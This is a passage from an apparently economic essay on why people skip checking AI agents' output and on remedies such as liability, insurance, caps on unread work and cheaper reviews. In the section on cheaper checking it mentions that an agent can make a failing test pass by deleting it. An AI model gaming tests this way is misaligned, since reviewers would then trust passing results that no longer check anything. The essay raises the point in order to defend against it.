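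The EU's AI Act will require human oversight of high-risk systems once its rules for those systems apply. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) points out that the technical standard for this duty must define what counts as effective oversight when agents work in a chain and no person sees the intermediate results. A rule requiring a person to approve every step would be easy to enforce but might add little scrutiny, because people already approve nearly every step that Claude Code asks them about. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that oversight can also be expensive enough to undermine the reason for using agents.

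Liability has less effect on a firm that couldn't pay for the damage its agents might do. Suppose a start-up has $1 million in assets, and its agents have a 1% chance each year of doing $10 million of damage. The expected damage is $100,000, but the owners can lose only the firm's $1 million, so their expected loss is $10,000. They won't spend $40,000 on checks that would prevent the damage.

An insurer that covered the full $10 million would have to charge at least $100,000 without the checks and could charge much less with them, so an insured firm would pay for the checks. But the owners would be better off with neither insurance nor checks, so a customer or the law has to require the insurance.

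Insurers have been moving away from this kind of cover. According to *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026), ordinary business policies used to cover many AI losses simply because they didn't exclude AI. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which drafts the standard forms for most American general liability policies, introduced optional exclusions for harm "arising out of" generative AI. Insurers have little past data on such losses, and one error can repeat quickly. Lyons gives the example of a faulty inspection system that passes an entire production run before anyone notices, leading to thousands of identical claims.

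It isn't clear how widely insurers will use the exclusions. In July, someone who had helped write them told Carrier Management (2026) that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported that the market was still split in September. An exclusion gives a large firm more reason to check, because it has to pay for its own mistakes. The exclusion has much less effect on the start-up, whose victims may go unpaid.

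From January 2027, Cowbell will sell a policy covering agents that exceed their authority, act without a required approval or produce inaccurate output, according to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026). Such a policy could lead firms to check their agents less unless the premium depends on how carefully they check.

A design from Harbor, a San Francisco start-up, might avoid this. Harbor plans to monitor all of a company's agents, block bad actions and cover the remaining risk itself, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). It would then see what it was insuring, and would lose money when its monitoring missed something. But the $10 million it has raised wouldn't cover many large losses.

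Catalini and colleagues expect firms that can guarantee and insure their agents' results to gain an advantage over firms that only generate output. If customers do choose suppliers for those guarantees and that insurance, competition would reward checking agents' work.

### Limiting how much people start

Writing a grant proposal used to take so long that few people wrote many. *Optimal Large-Contest Design* (2026) mentions a surge in research funding proposals that people have linked to AI, which might reduce the effort required to almost nothing. When effort no longer limits the number of entries, a cap can do so instead, like the limit of five papers per author at STOC 2027.

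For a software team, a cap on unread work makes more sense than a cap on tasks. Miriam can read sixteen results a day and Ruth eight, so a cap of eight tasks each would waste half of Miriam's time. If nobody may have more than three unread results at once, anyone who reaches three has to read one before starting another task. Miriam could still work twice as fast as Ruth, while Daniel would have to start reading his results or stop at three.

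Daniel could also mark his results as read without opening them. To make that harder, the team could require a colleague's approval and have everyone review one change for each change they submit. At 50 minutes a review, his 42 tasks in a day would commit him to 35 hours of reading other people's code. He would probably submit fewer, though he might also skim the reviews.

When a reviewer is nearly overloaded, giving her even slightly less to check can greatly shorten delays, so she has less reason to skim.

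Teams can check some actions more closely than others. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) acknowledges that people can't approve each action in a long chain. It recommends that they make decisions at set points chosen by risk and reversibility, review work in batches, and relax requirements for agents that have proved reliable. Relaxing requirements depends on accurate records, because an agent will appear to make few mistakes if nobody reads its work.

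Some limits work only if they bind everyone. Ruth and Daniel might both vote for a rule against merging unread code that neither would follow alone, like the parents who wanted AI banned for all students but still let their own child use it. A team can adopt such a rule at its next meeting, but rival firms would find it harder because an agreement to limit output might break competition law. An industry-wide limit would probably have to come from a regulator, a professional body or large customers.

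### Making checking cheaper

GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them* describes a ten-minute review. The reviewer looks for changes to the tests, searches for code that duplicates existing functions, and follows the most important logic from input to output. At that speed, Ruth could set and review her twenty tasks in under seven hours. She would miss more than in a fifty-minute reading, though GitHub gives no figures for how much more.

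The guide also advises reviewers to ask for a smaller change if the one submitted touches more than five unrelated files or they can't describe its purpose in one sentence. An automated reviewer should deal with obvious mistakes first, but a person should still review the change. GitHub sells an automated reviewer that has done more than 60 million reviews.

Tests take less effort than any other check, but an agent can make a failing test pass by deleting it. GitHub therefore tells reviewers to block any change that weakens the tests unless its author can justify it. For a bug fix, they should ask for a new test that fails on the old code.

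Training workers to check may be another cheap option. In Huang and colleagues' example, the worker with an efficiency of 0.5 and a checking ability of 0.3 falls just short of the employer's standard. The worker could reach it by gaining either 0.02 in checking ability or 0.10 in efficiency. Huang and colleagues conclude that training in checking is usually better value, though they assume that a point of either ability costs the same to gain.

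When better tools make checking faster, people may use the time they save to delegate more. In the two-rival model, suppose better tools double the rate at which checking reduces harm (a rises from 4 to 8). With the smallest prize, workers cut their checking from 40% of their time to 29%, and their output rises from 24 to 28, but expected harm falls from 20 to 10. With the largest prize, workers go from not checking at all to spending 9% of their time on it, and harm falls from 100 to 50.

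So workers in this model give up some, but not all, of the benefit. This result is somewhat optimistic because delegating more doesn't add new errors in the model. The evidence from real workplaces is only suggestive. The records from the company that doubled its output don't show whether people commented less because automated reviews became more common. Better displays can also lead people to delegate more, as the interface for tracking coding agents did.

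### If rivalry isn't the cause

People may check too little because they want to save effort, their employer gives them too much work, or they are tired. Some remedies would still help in those cases.

| Remedy | How it could fail | If rivalry isn't the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Count errors before rewarding people | Bugs surface late, or nobody can trace them | Helps if pay depends on the score |
| Audit finished work | Penalties are too small, or auditors can't tell what people read | Helps, with smaller penalties |
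| Flatten the prizes | People work less, or the ablest leave | Does little |
| Pay for checking | People fake it | Helps those who were saving effort |
| Hold individuals responsible | They have no time to check | Helps only if they can refuse work |
| Make firms liable or insured | Firms can't pay, or premiums ignore checking | Helps |
| Cap unread work | People approve it without reading | Helps overloaded reviewers |
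| Make checking cheaper | People use the time to delegate more | Helps |

Flattening the prizes is the riskiest choice for a firm that doesn't know why its staff skip checks. If they skip them to save effort, flatter prizes will lead them to work somewhat less hard and check little more. Tests, automated checkers and a cap on unread work are safer first steps because they don't depend on why staff skip checks. Audits cost more, but they produce evidence about the cause. If people close to a promotion skip far more checks than colleagues with the same workload, the firm has a reason to review its prizes.
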